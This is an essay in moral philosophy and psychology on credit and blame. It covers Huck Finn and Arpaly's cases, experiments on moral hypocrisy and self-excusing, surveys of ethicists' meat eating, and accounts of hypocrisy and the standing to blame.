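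Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, discusses a version of the story in which Huck instead finds the willpower to turn Jim in. Enkrasia is self-control, and in inverse enkrasia a person does wrong by following a mistaken judgment instead of what he really cares about. In another of his examples, a generous admirer of Ayn Rand notices that she keeps failing to be selfish, exerts self-control, and scornfully refuses to help a local charity. Rudy-Hiller thinks both are to blame because, this once, they took something to be a good enough reason to disregard other people, even though neither act shows what the person is really like.

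Someone might object that Huck couldn't have turned Jim in unless he cared a little about property rights. Rudy-Hiller replies that a norm can influence people who don't care about it. For example, a man who has kept kosher since childhood may realise that he doesn't care about the rules. If Rudy-Hiller is right, neither a clear conscience nor a good heart excuses this Huck. He may deserve less blame on Holly Smith's idea that an act must represent enough of the person, since most of him opposed turning Jim in, but the harm to Jim would be the same.

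### The case for openness

Suppose a planter's son and a Quaker's son each believe what their fathers taught them about slavery, and neither will listen to anyone who disagrees. The Quaker's son is right, but because of where he was born, and if his father was wrong about something else, he will hold that mistaken belief just as firmly. Everybody is wrong about something, and people who are open to reasons have some chance of finding out what.

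Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of luck affects the credit people deserve. Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, argues that an act has moral worth only if the person does it out of concern for doing right and knows that it is right. Arpaly's Huck doesn't know that he is doing right, so by this standard he deserves no credit. Neil Sinhababu objects to the knowledge requirement in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases* (2024). In his example, two people text a moral question to a wise rabbi. One gets the rabbi's answer, while the other gets a reply from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone and happens to give the same answer. Only the first person has knowledge, but Sinhababu thinks they deserve equal credit for acting on what they were told. Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, doesn't think the example succeeds.

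Sinhababu seems right about the single act, since both people asked someone they had good reason to trust. But anyone who keeps texting the thief will soon get bad advice. So the argument from luck better supports conclusions about how people will behave in future than about the credit they deserve now.

It also works better against dogma than against concern for others. If the Quaker's son hates slavery because he can't bear what it does to people, he is responding to what makes it wrong, so it is no accident that he is right. But concern often covers too few people. Huck cares about Jim, whom he knows, but still believes that Miss Watson owned Jim and that he has robbed her. Himmler cared only about people of his own blood. Concern needs to extend to people one has never met, and argument can sometimes extend it.

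Huck's story gives some support to this. In the last part of the novel, he goes along with Tom Sawyer's callous and unnecessary tricks on Jim. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn’s Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the book, and especially of this part, doesn't support the lessons that Bennett and Arpaly draw. Holton is wary of these chapters because Twain seems to have stopped bothering about Huck's psychology in them. But they fit Bennett's warning that a kind person without principles will sometimes fail to be kind. Arpaly accepts part of the point. She says that some good acts, such as voting for the right candidate, are very hard for people who can't think well about moral questions, and that people have a duty not to let themselves become too unreflective or uninformed.

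Openness may be a virtue because, like courage, it corrects for something people are bad at. *Open mindedness as a corrective virtue* takes this approach to the virtues from Philippa Foot, and treats open-mindedness as the corrective to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already thinks. This would make it most valuable where people most want to be right, as Dana does about the money. Song, in *The moral virtue of open-mindedness*, thinks this sort of account leaves out how open-mindedness also helps people to live well with one another. Mr Potter would treat the Baileys better by hearing them out, even if they turned out to be wrong about the savings and loan.

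### The case for the right reasons

People who are open to reasons can be persuaded by bad arguments as well as good ones. In a later paper, also called *Moral Worth*, Arpaly imagines two women who have always behaved well. Diana de Dicto does what is right because it is right. Deirdre de Rey does it because she cares about things like people's wellbeing and freedom. A very clever teacher convinces them both that morality requires something that is in fact wrong. Diana starts doing it immediately. Deirdre says "screw morality, I am not going to do that."

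Arpaly uses the pair to argue that we can't credit both motives. Suppose that wanting to do right, whatever right may be, is enough to earn credit. Then it should also excuse people who act on it and do something terrible through an honest moral mistake, including a sincere Nazi. Mistakes can remove credit as well as blame. Anne's mistake about the cyanide excused her, and by the same reasoning Eve gets no credit if she gives Sasha a vitamin thinking it is poison. So if thinking an act right excuses people from blame, thinking it wrong should deprive them of credit, and Huck gets none. Anyone who wants to credit Huck therefore has to deny that Diana's motive earns any credit.

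This shows that a choice is needed but not which option is right, since Sliwa could accept that Huck gets no credit. A critic could also reject the first step and hold that a motive can earn people credit when they do right without excusing everything else it leads them to do. Even so, the story of the clever teacher is a serious problem for anyone who puts openness first, because Diana can check his argument only against other arguments, and he is better at those than she is.

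Deirdre's case also has a problem, because stubborn people sound just like her. A planter who has lost an argument with an abolitionist might also say he won't change, whatever morality requires. Arpaly can tell them apart because she stipulates that the teacher is wrong and that Deirdre cares about the right things. Nobody has that guarantee in their own case. The best anyone can do is ask what they are protecting by refusing to change. Deirdre is protecting the people the new rule would hurt, while the planter is protecting his property.

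Rationalisers also need clever arguments. Edwards's argument for infinite punishment is neat, but someone with more pity might have taken its conclusion as proof that an earlier step was wrong. Cyrus felt pity and argued himself out of it. Another argument might have helped either of them, but so would looking more steadily at the damned, in Edwards's case, or at the cow, in Cyrus's.

Several writers on open-mindedness accept that it isn't always good. *Open mindedness as a corrective virtue* takes up the philosopher Jeremy Fantl's worry that open-minded people risk losing true beliefs. Khorasanee, in *Being openminded about openmindedness* (2024), describes open-mindedness as an impartial way of weighing things, and says that whether it is a virtue depends on the circumstances. It isn't admirable, for example, to reconsider whether to enslave one's neighbours every time someone plausible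 suggests it.

Arpaly's view would join the two sides. According to Kwong (2015), she holds that open-mindedness is a moral virtue when it expresses moral concern. An example in her 2002 paper shows how this could work. Hans Miklas, a character in a novel by Klaus Mann, joins the Nazi party early because he is disgusted by corruption and wants social justice. When Hitler comes to power and promotes men like him, he sees that injustice and corruption have increased, and he denounces the regime even though doing so destroys him. He noticed because he cared about justice, whereas a careerist in the same job would have had no reason to look.

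This is the most convincing account of how openness and concern are related, but it doesn't cover people who care deeply and still won't listen, such as parents who are sure they know what is best for a grown child. Concern gives people a reason to find out whether they are doing harm, but they also need enough humility to think they might be.

### Four people

The four people in the table come from this debate. Huck's entry follows Arpaly's reading of him, and Ron's is based on the assumption that he would never listen to an argument against his views. "Right reasons" here means the considerations that make an act right, so Diana's wish to do right doesn't count as one.

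| Person | If openness matters more | If acting from the right reasons matters more |
|---|---|---|
| **Wilfred Owen:** open, moved by the right reasons | Credit for letting experience overturn a principle he had held. He would be at fault only if he then refused to hear the case for fighting on. | Credit for being moved by what happened to the men around him. No obvious fault. |
| **Huck:** closed, moved by the right reasons | No credit beyond the good result, which was lucky. At fault for never questioning slavery. | Full credit for saving Jim. His beliefs are bad, but they don't spoil the act. |
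| **Diana:** open, not moved by the right reasons | Credit for changing her conduct as soon as she is convinced. At fault if she is too easily convinced. | No credit, even when she does right. At fault because other people matter to her only if an argument says so. |
| **Ron:** closed, not moved by the right reasons | No credit. At fault for refusing to listen. | No credit, even for sparing Tamara. At fault for caring about her ethnicity and not her life. |

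The Dana who rationalises is in much the same position as Ron while she wants the money. The candid Dana sees exactly what is wrong with keeping the money, which is more than Huck ever sees about slavery, but seeing this doesn't move her, so she doesn't fit any of the rows.

Huck and Diana are hard to compare. If Diana had grown up in Missouri, she would have turned Jim in, because she would have thought it was right. Jim was far safer with Huck, and Huck should get the credit for that one act because he was moved by Jim. But if someone had sent Diana a good book against slavery, she would have changed her mind and set about freeing people she had never met, while Huck would have gone on thinking that he was a thief. Patrick Henry received such a book and agreed with it, but he kept his slaves.

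## Whether people who see their own inconsistency change

Patrick Henry saw that he was doing wrong and went on doing it, but one case does not show how people usually behave. Aristotle and Butler expected people who recognise a fault to be more likely, on the whole, to correct it than people who have explained it away. Psychologists have tested parts of this prediction, mostly in short experiments where participants had little to lose.

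### Coins and mirrors

In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked people to divide two tasks, in private, between themselves and someone they would never meet. One task was easy and earned a raffle ticket with a chance of winning $30. The other was dull and earned nothing. Their 1997 paper *In a Very Different Voice* reports that in the first experiment 16 of 20 participants took the better task, and only one said afterwards that this was moral.

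The researchers then told a new group that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and left them alone with a coin. Ten of the 20 flipped it. Nine of those ten took the better task, though a fair coin would have given it to about five. Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, reports that 90% of those who didn't flip also took it. Everyone then rated the morality of their decision from 1 to 9. Those who took the better task after flipping gave themselves 7.11 on average, and those who took it without flipping gave themselves 3.56.

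Some of the flippers had won honestly, so their average doesn't show what the cheats thought of themselves. Batson's team later labelled the two sides of the coin, so that nobody could misread the result, and secretly watched the flips. The cheats rated themselves 5.56, against 3.89 for those who took the better task without flipping. The two groups are much like the two Danas. Both took what they wanted, but those who didn't flip admitted that it wasn't very moral, while the cheats thought rather better of themselves. The experiment didn't follow them any further, so we don't know which group would have been fairer the next day.

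Larger studies have confirmed the bias, though the amount of cheating varies. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, ran online versions with a 5-minute and a 20-minute arithmetic task. In their largest study, 242 of 607 people chose to flip a coin of their own, and 69% of them then took the short task. A fair coin should have given about 121 of them the long task, and 74 accepted it, so roughly three in five of those who lost the flip kept to the result. By the same reckoning, only one in five did so in Batson's experiment. But in another of the online studies, a supposedly random computer draw always gave people the long task, and 88% of 233 people took the short one anyway. In the largest study, people who said that being moral was central to who they were were less likely to take the short task without flipping, but those who flipped seem to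 have cheated as much as anyone else.

It isn't clear how much the cheats were deceiving themselves. *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?* describes four experiments with 320 people, who were willing to let a coin decide how to divide money only if they could fudge the result. The researchers took this to suggest that such people don't deceive themselves and mainly want to look good to others. If so, many of Batson's participants cheated even though they saw their own inconsistency.

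Sie doubts that Batson's participants did anything wrong. She imagines someone who is helping a stranger pick up dropped groceries and notices an expensive-looking bracelet within reach. If a second helper arrives a moment later, the first has no duty to toss a coin for it. Batson's participants may have been in a similar position, since luck had given them the choice, and they may have felt guilty only because the researchers brought up fairness. This is a reasonable defence of people who never touched the coin, but a weaker one of those who flipped it, lost and took the better task anyway.

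In one of Batson's variations, participants faced a mirror, which psychologists use to make people more aware of themselves, on the theory that self-aware people compare their conduct with their standards. The coin flippers showed no bias, and 62% of those who didn't flip took the better task, compared with about 90% before the mirror was added. Ross (2011) cites a 1976 experiment by Diener and Wallbom in which 71% of undergraduates cheated on an anagram task in a room without a mirror, but only 7% did in a room with one.

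Facing a mirror made participants behave more morally only when the researchers had told them beforehand what would be fair. Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, also tried the mirror without drawing attention to any standard, and found that it made people behave less morally. According to Sie, four of the participants in that small group said that the most moral thing was to give oneself the better task, an answer nobody had given in earlier experiments. So self-awareness seems to have made people want their standards and their conduct to match, but some achieved this by changing the standard. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that self-examination will be enough, since most people who examine themselves have nobody to remind them what is fair.

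The mirror groups were small, though, and larger tests of related ideas have found no such effect. In 2008 Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that recalling the Ten Commandments made people cheat less on a puzzle test. They claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles, on average, than people who had recalled ten books they read at school. Twenty-five laboratories later repeated the experiment with 5,786 people. In the main analysis of the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, people who had recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles on average. Huynh, Stratmann and Rilke (2024), in *No influence of simple moral awareness cues on cheating behaviour*, got a similar result online with 551 people. Recalling commandments is different from looking in a mirror, so Batson may still be right about mirrors, but his result is too weakly supported to rely on until someone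 repeats it with far more people.

### Whether people excuse themselves automatically

People who judge themselves leniently without thinking may never see the fault. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno, then at Northeastern University, tested this in 2008 with a version of Batson's experiment. The journalist Sharon Begley, in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, reports that 87 of 94 people gave themselves the easy task and left a hard one for a stranger. They rated the fairness of their own choice 4.5 on average, and the same choice by somebody else 3.1, where 7 was extremely fair.

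Other participants, who had to keep seven digits in mind while they judged what they had done, were as hard on themselves as on other people. Schwitzgebel's *Working to Ignore Our Vice* (2008) explains that this is surprising because leniency should have survived the distraction if it were automatic. People apparently begin by judging their own act as they would anyone's, and then have to do some mental work to excuse it. This fits Butler's claim that self-deceivers suspect the truth. It also suggests that thinking harder about one's conduct can make things worse. Schwitzgebel suspects that moral reflection sometimes improves behaviour and sometimes only strengthens people's excuses.

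Dana's excuses took thought, but she didn't notice that she was making them for the sake of the money. So DeSteno's more optimistic conclusion, that people can control their excuses because making them takes thought, doesn't follow.

Begley says that the experiment had the same people judge themselves and then someone else, while Schwitzgebel says that a separate group watched and judged the other person. If Schwitzgebel is right, the experiment showed a bias on average but didn't show that any individual applied a double standard. Alicke, Gordon and Rose, in *Hypocrisy*, make this criticism of an earlier experiment by the same two psychologists.

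In that earlier experiment, from 2007, Valdesolo and DeSteno found that people extend their leniency to members of their own group, even when the group is meaningless. Claire Robertson, Madison Akles and Jay Van Bavel repeated it in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (2024) with 610 people instead of the original 76, and didn't get the same result. According to the Association for Psychological Science's article *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, participants generally thought members of the other group had acted just as fairly as they had themselves. A second experiment, with 606 Democrats and Republicans, however, found that people judged political opponents more harshly than their own side. Neither experiment tested the effect of memorising digits, but the failed replication casts doubt on the leniency that the digits were supposed to remove.

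The newest study to use the digit-memory task, *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025), supports the original finding but also complicates it. Researchers in China asked 150 students to judge wrongdoing in short stories, some about themselves and some about other people. Students with nothing difficult to remember rated their own wrongdoing about half a point more acceptable than other people's. The gap almost disappeared among students who had to remember a string such as "f594jn8", but it doubled to a full point in a third group, who had first done a tiring exercise in naming colours.

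A second experiment, with 208 students, complicated the picture. Students who first looked at frightening or violent pictures were more lenient towards themselves than those who saw neutral ones, and memorising a string now made them more lenient still. If guilt works like other unpleasant feelings, making people feel bad about a fault could lead them to excuse it. But guilt about something one has done may work quite differently from distress at pictures of blood and scary animals. The size of the effects is also puzzling, because students in the first experiment said the memory task had hardly interfered with their reading, yet it eliminated their bias.

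### Confronting people with their own record

Mirrors and digits only change how much attention people pay to themselves. A more direct method is to get people to state a standard and then show them that they have broken it. In a 1994 study by Jeff Stone and colleagues, as Alicke and colleagues describe it, young adults endorsed safe sex and then had to recall times when they hadn't practised it. When they could buy condoms at the end, they bought more than participants who hadn't done both.

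This experiment comes closest of those here to what Aristotle and Butler predicted, because the participants admitted a fault and then did something about it. But buying condoms is only a step towards using them, and it was an easier step than any available to Henry, since the condoms were for sale in front of people who had just embarrassed themselves.

Stone's method comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when they notice an inconsistency in themselves and try to relieve the discomfort. They can change their conduct, as Stone's participants did, or their attitudes. In the best-known test of attitude change, researchers get people to write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that people will move towards the essay's view much more if they felt free to refuse than if they felt they had no choice.

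In 2024 David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues published a replication of this test by 39 laboratories, with 4,898 participants. They found no significant difference in attitudes between people who had felt free to refuse and people who hadn't. Both groups moved towards what they had written, compared with people who wrote about something neutral, but the theory predicts that choice will make a difference. So the classic evidence that people adjust their attitudes to relieve dissonance is weaker than textbooks long implied. The replication didn't test Stone's procedure, which still needs a large replication.

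Pointing out an inconsistency often has little effect. In *Harnessing Moral Psychology to Reduce Meat Consumption*, the philosophers Joshua May and Victor Kumar describe studies in which researchers drew attention to inconsistencies such as condemning dog fighting while eating factory-farmed meat. People's attitudes to meat barely changed, and May and Kumar point out that people can also become consistent by accepting dog fighting. In another study, people read either ethical or health reasons for vegetarianism. Those who read the ethical reasons expressed a stronger belief that humans matter more than other animals.

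May and Kumar also discuss three studies in which meat eaters learned how farmed animals suffer. In one, participants watched a series of videos over a month. Many weren't affected, and some came to see meat as less of a moral issue than before. Those who came to see it as more of a moral issue tended to report guilt, disgust, anger or sadness, and to say that the videos had made them think about their values. May and Kumar conclude that noticing an inconsistency helps people change when they also feel something for the victims. That seems likely, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to feel guilty, so those who did may have been more ready to change from the start.

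### Ethics professors and their dinners

Professors of ethics ought to be good at seeing their own inconsistencies, since their work involves comparing principles with cases. In 2009 Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust sent a questionnaire to professors in five American states. Among other things, they asked how good or bad it is to eat the meat of mammals regularly, and what percentage of income a typical professor should give to charity. Later in the questionnaire they asked what the professors did themselves. The table gives figures from Schwitzgebel's *The Moral Lives of Ethicists* (2015).

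| Professors | Rated eating mammals' meat as bad | Income a professor should give | Income they said they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 7% | 4% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 5% | 3% |
| Other professors | 19% | 5% | 4% |

Thirty-seven percent of the ethicists said they had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with about 38% of all respondents. The ethicists' stricter opinions seem to have made no difference to their meals or donations. Women and younger professors also condemned eating meat more than others did, but Schwitzgebel reports that they ate about as much of it.

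These figures don't prove that any particular ethicist was inconsistent, but it is very unlikely that every ethicist who condemned meat abstained that evening. This is arithmetically possible, since 60% and 37% add up to less than 100%, but the 40% who didn't condemn meat would have had to eat it on more than nine evenings in ten. If the other professors who condemned meat had also abstained, their colleagues who didn't condemn it would have eaten it on about half of evenings. There is no obvious reason why ethicists with no objection to meat would eat it so much more often than other professors with no objection.

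The survey also relied on what people said about themselves, and one dinner is a crude measure of a diet. Someone who had cut down from seven meat dinners a week to three could easily have answered yes. Schwitzgebel and Rust could check some other answers, such as those about voting, against records, and found no sign that ethicists reported their behaviour more or less accurately than other professors.

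Schwitzgebel suggests that people aim to be about as good as their peers, but he also offers other explanations. Moral philosophy may have no effect on behaviour, or ethicists may think mostly about problems too abstract to come up in everyday life. Perhaps people become ethicists because they need arguments to behave as well as others do by instinct, in which case ethics would have improved them. A single survey can't separate these explanations; that would take something like a study of the same people before and after they trained in ethics.

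Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner later surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists there also behaved no better than other professors on most matters, but eating meat was an exception. Schwitzgebel takes their study as evidence that German-speaking philosophers may eat less meat than non-philosophers. So the American finding about meat may depend on the country or the decade, but the broader finding that ethicists don't behave better overall has held up.

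### Classes on the ethics of meat

Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer ran an experiment to test whether an argument changes behaviour. Surveys can't show this, because professors choose what to study. At the University of California, Riverside, the researchers assigned 1,332 students in philosophy classes to study either an argument for vegetarianism or one for giving to charity. They then checked receipts from campus restaurants, so they didn't have to rely on the students' memories. Before the class, 52% of purchases in each group contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% for students who had studied the vegetarianism argument and stayed at 52% for the others.

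May and Kumar call this effect small, but they think any effect is remarkable given how attached people are to meat, and they say it lasted several weeks. When surveyed, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, against 29% of the others. The class seems to have persuaded about one student in seven, and meat purchases also fell by about a seventh. Probably a larger number of students cut down a little, though the fall would have been roughly the same if every newly persuaded student had given up meat and nobody else had changed. Either way, the students' conduct changed along with their opinions, whereas the ethics professors' conduct had not.

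Perhaps the difference is that the students had only just changed their minds. Someone who has recently accepted an argument may act on it for a few weeks, then slip back or find a reason to reject it. Ethicists who have taught the same argument for twenty years have had time to get used to ignoring it. May and Kumar note that most vegetarians and vegans eventually go back to eating meat, and suggest that later rationalisations may be part of the reason. If they are right, many people start out like Cyrus and end up like Maxine, but the change happens too slowly to be seen in a study that lasts only a month.

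May and Kumar also think there are fewer people like Cyrus than philosophers suppose. Many writers blame weakness of will for the amount of meat people eat, but in surveys over half of Americans say most farmed animals are treated well, and three-quarters say they usually buy humane products. Since the vast majority of meat comes from factory farms, many of these people must be mistaken. They haven't admitted a fault, so their failure to change isn't evidence about whether admitting one leads people to change.

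The other obstacle is what May and Kumar, borrowing a term from Cialdini, call social proof. People treat what others do as evidence of what is right, just as they assume a crowded restaurant is good. Vegetarians and former vegetarians say that their greatest difficulties are social. At three conferences in Denmark, far more people had the vegetarian lunch when it was the default and they had to tick a box to get meat. They needn't have admitted anything to themselves or resisted any temptation. If changing the default affects what people eat more than changing their minds does, admitting that one falls short may matter less to conduct than Aristotle or Butler thought.

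May and Kumar give one large-scale example of people noticing an inconsistency and correcting it in the right direction. Over the past few decades, many Americans learned that a friend or relative was gay. They saw how stigma hurt someone they loved, and reasoned that if this person didn't deserve it, strangers didn't either. This is a historical explanation, not an experiment, and many other things changed in those decades. But it fits the studies of meat eaters, since affection gave people a reason to give up the prejudice rather than the principle. Changing was also easier for them than for Henry, because they could stop looking down on gay people without giving up an income.

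### What would settle the question

Researchers would have to spend years following both people who admit to a continuing fault and people who justify it. They would need to record what each person said at the start, because people who change often remember having always had doubts. They would also have to repeat the interviews, because people who don't change may move from admission to excuses. Evidence of conduct should come from receipts, bank records or something equally hard to fake.

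Researchers would also need to find people before they change. Pleasants was no longer inconsistent once he had freed the people he held, so a researcher looking for slaveholders with troubled consciences after that would have found Henry but missed Pleasants. Similarly, ethicists who have said for decades that eating meat is wrong, and still eat it, are the people who didn't change after admitting their inconsistency, so any study that starts with them will make admission look ineffective.

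Such a study would have to be much larger than Batson's. If, for example, 15% of people who admit a fault gave it up within three years, and 10% of people who justify it did, researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even then, those who admitted the fault might have changed because they cared more about it from the beginning. To find out whether admission itself helps, researchers could randomly assign people with the same fault to two groups, and ask one to write each month about what was wrong with it and the other to write the best defence they could. If the first group changed no more than the second, Butler would need another reason for preferring candour.

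## Whether admitting a fault changes one's right to criticise others

Admitting a fault might be better for other people even if it never improves the person who admits it. A smoker who admits that he smokes may still be able to tell others not to, but people resent a critic who hides the same fault or can't see it in himself. Philosophers use the term "standing to blame" for the right to criticise someone for a fault, and most of them think hypocrites lose it. They disagree about who counts as a hypocrite and what is wrong with hypocrisy, so they also disagree about whether admitting a fault helps a critic keep that standing.

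Alicke and colleagues describe a good test case. Dan, a teacher who has smoked for ten years, tells his students that smoking is unhealthy and addictive. In one version he also tells them that he smokes, in another he doesn't mention it, and in a third he says he doesn't smoke.

### Who counts as a hypocrite

In *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, Rossi argues that inconsistency is hypocritical only when it shows pretentiousness, self-righteousness, complacency or partiality. In each case, the person represents himself as better than he is. If Dan, a teacher who smokes, tells his students that he does, he isn't misrepresenting himself, so he isn't a hypocrite. If he lies about it, he is a hypocrite. If he keeps quiet, the case is harder to judge, because he may be encouraging his students to think he doesn't smoke, or the subject may never have come up.

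Admitting a fault doesn't always clear someone of hypocrisy. Rossi illustrates this with two invented versions of Ted Haggard, an evangelical preacher who condemned gay sex from the pulpit while secretly having it. In both versions, Haggard sincerely believes that gay sex is wrong. In the first, he lapses once, confesses publicly, resigns and stops condemning other people, and Rossi doesn't think him a hypocrite. In the second, he has lost his post and keeps lapsing. He feels guilty each time but soon puts it out of his mind, because he wants to go on thinking of himself as pious. He also privately blames other men for the same thing, and is angriest with those who plead moral weakness. Rossi thinks this second Haggard is a hypocrite because, although he has admitted the fault to himself, he expects others to take responsibility for theirs and doesn't do so himself.

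Rossi also counts many self-deceived people as hypocrites. If Polly, the geologist, deceived herself about why she took the job with BP, she was pretending to herself that she thought more carefully than she did. On this account, people who rationalise are often hypocrites, and people who admit their faults often aren't. But this doesn't give Butler a new argument against self-deceit, because Rossi makes vice part of the definition of hypocrisy. We have to decide that Polly was complacent or self-righteous before we can call her a hypocrite.

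Bartel (2019), in *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia*, thinks the word "hypocrisy" adds nothing to moral criticism. Some of the people it describes are lying about their values, and what they do is wrong only if the lie is. The rest sincerely hold a value but are too weak-willed to live up to it. Bartel calls that irrational, but doesn't think it makes the act any more immoral. A smoker who scolds his children for smoking is still giving them good advice. Weak-willed people do lose some credibility, because anyone who catches them can't easily tell whether they are weak or lying. Dan removes most of that doubt by telling his students that he smokes.

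The self-deceived critic doesn't fit either of Bartel's categories well. King David wasn't lying when he raged at the rich man in Nathan's parable. Bartel could call him weak-willed for committing adultery, since he presumably believed it was wrong. But his hypocrisy seems to lie in his anger at someone else a year later, and weakness of will doesn't explain what was wrong with that anger.

Bloomfield argues in *The Character of the Hypocrite* that hypocrisy is the use of a double standard to gain a wrongful advantage, which people can do without realising it. He considers self-deceived hypocrisy a kind of negligence, because most adults could know themselves well enough to avoid it, but he makes an exception for people who couldn't. His example is Bates, a dull and unreflective man who could not cope for years after his mother died, and who now criticises his cousin for not coping better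 as his own mother is dying. Bloomfield thinks Bates isn't to blame if he is incapable of noticing the similarity.

Like Rossi, Bloomfield separates acting hypocritically, which almost everyone does at times, from being a hypocrite. The special problem with hypocrites is that nobody can trust what they say. Bloomfield thinks this is equally true whether they are manipulative, self-deceived or weak-willed. That is too harsh on weak-willed people who are open about their failings. Dan's students know exactly where he fails to follow his own advice, whereas a self-deceived critic can't warn anyone about a fault he doesn't know he has.

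What a person admits also matters, as two parents in Bloomfield's article illustrate. One finds her child about to take LSD and begs him not to, because she took it at his age and had a terrible experience. The other punishes her child for smoking marijuana at a concert, which the whole family knows she used to do, and says that it wasn't bad for her but might be for him. Both are open about what they did, but only the first says it was a mistake. Bloomfield thinks the first parent applies one standard to everybody, while the second has one for herself and another for her child. By the same reasoning, Dan is in a better position if he says he wishes he had never started than if he says he can handle it.

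### The standing to blame

So far Dan has only warned his students, which isn't the same as blaming them. Suppose he catches one of them smoking and angrily tells her off, and she asks who he is to talk. She may agree that she shouldn't smoke and still think that he has no right to be angry with her.

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocrites deny other people equal standing. Fritz and Miller explain his reasoning in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*. Everyone has an interest in avoiding moral criticism. People who break a moral rule give up their protection from criticism, and so must anyone who blames them and has broken the same rule. The blamer must therefore examine his own conduct and accept criticism for it. A hypocrite exposes others to criticism while shielding himself, as if his interests mattered more than theirs.

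On Wallace's view, admitting the fault to the student would strengthen Dan's right to criticise others, because she could then criticise him in return. Admitting it only to himself would help less, because although he would have examined his own conduct, she still couldn't criticise him for it.

Fritz and Miller doubt that this explanation covers every case. Someone who silently despises others for a fault he excuses in himself hasn't exposed them to anything, yet there still seems to be something wrong with his attitude. They locate the problem in an uneven disposition to blame. A hypocrite is disposed to blame other people for breaking a rule but not to blame himself, and nothing justifies the difference. Their argument that this costs him his standing has five steps:

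1. Someone who is hypocritical about a rule has an uneven disposition to blame people for breaking it.
2. Having that disposition means rejecting, at least implicitly, the idea that the rule applies impartially.
3. Morality is impartial because people are equal, so he also rejects their equality where this rule is concerned.
4. People's equality is what gives each of them the right to blame others.
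5. Someone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right.

They compare him to a son who disowns his parents and returns years later to claim his inheritance. He was entitled to it only as their son, so he gave up the claim when he disowned them.

The fifth step is the weakest. Fritz and Miller exempt inalienable rights from it, but the right to blame may be one of them. Their argument implies that a habitual thief who has never felt guilty about stealing has no right to resent someone who burgles his house, which is hard to accept. Philosophers still disagree about this kind of argument. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends it against critics who deny that rejecting equality is what makes hypocrites lose their standing.

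On Fritz and Miller's view, a wrongdoer can keep the standing to blame others without telling anyone what he did. In their main example, Jeff and Kate both cheat on a law school entrance test, and Jeff reproaches Kate for it. If he feels remorse and blames himself too, he isn't a hypocrite. Nina, who often lies out of weakness and feels awful every time, isn't a hypocrite either if she blames someone else for lying, because she treats that person as she treats herself. Her frequent lies are some evidence that she doesn't mind lying, but if she does mind, they don't affect her standing. People who have lost their standing can regain it by coming to judge themselves as they judge others.

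But someone can admit a fault without blaming themselves for it. Fritz and Miller take blame to involve a feeling as well as a belief. The feeling is resentment or indignation when we blame someone else, and guilt when we blame ourselves. The Dana who admits that she is stealing has the belief, but she may not feel guilty. If she doesn't, but would be indignant at a stranger who did the same, her disposition to blame is uneven and her honesty with herself doesn't restore her standing. The same is true of Dan if he cheerfully tells the whole class that he smokes and then tells off the student behind the gym.

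The Dana who rationalises also has an uneven disposition if she would still condemn a stranger for keeping the money. Once she has excused Julio for keeping his extra change too, she treats everyone alike, so she isn't a hypocrite about keeping change. But her standard is now worse than when she was a hypocrite. Calhoun wasn't a hypocrite about owning slaves either, since he didn't blame anyone for it.

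How Fritz and Miller's account applies to David is less clear. They allow that a woman who has forgotten making a rude remark isn't a hypocrite if she would blame herself on remembering it. David did blame himself, as soon as Nathan pointed out what he had done. If that is enough, David wasn't a hypocrite even while condemning the rich man. If it isn't, whether a person is disposed to blame himself must depend partly on whether he would notice the fault without help. The second answer fits David better, because he had not forgotten the murder and needed no help to notice the rich man's crime.

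Rossi objects that people can blame themselves as readily as they blame others and still be hypocrites, like his second Haggard. Suppose, for example, that in 1773 Patrick Henry had told a neighbour to free his slaves. Henry had already reproached himself for keeping his own, so Fritz and Miller's account would probably allow the criticism. But the neighbour could fairly have answered "after you", because Henry was demanding more of him than he was prepared to do himself. Henry would have been in a much better position to criticise a neighbour who called slavery a positive good, since he didn't share that fault.

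Fritz and Miller (2021) discuss a rival explanation, that hypocrites lack standing because they don't take the rule seriously. This would make it easier to explain what is wrong with Henry's demand, but harder to defend Nina. Although she feels bad about lying, other people may wonder how seriously she takes honesty if she has done nothing to stop.

Macalester Bell rejects the idea that hypocrites lose their standing to blame. As Fritz and Miller report, she points out that blame can also be petty, mean or arrogant, yet nobody thinks petty people lose the right to blame others. She adds that people can learn from the morally corrupt as well as from the pure. Fritz and Miller reply that blame can do good even when the person blaming has no right to do it. That distinction is fair, but it also limits how much standing matters. If the student gives up smoking because Dan shouted at her, his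 lack of standing will matter much less to her than her health.

### Losing moral authority

Dan's position looks different on Isserow and Klein's account in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* (2017). They think hypocrites are people who have undermined their own claim to moral authority by acting in ways that don't match their judgments. A moral authority is someone whose moral judgments a community takes especially seriously. People look to such a person to settle doubtful cases, and care more than usual about that person's disapproval. Priests and community leaders are the obvious examples, but anyone can claim a little authority on a subject by moralising about it to friends.

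People who condemn something usually give the impression that they don't do it themselves. Isserow and Klein think a speaker can remove that impression with what they call a disowning preface, such as "I'm not in a position to criticise him, but…". The preface lowers the risk of reproach because the speaker is claiming less authority. The criticism may still be true, as when a friend who owns many furs says it is wrong to buy a mink coat and gives good reasons.

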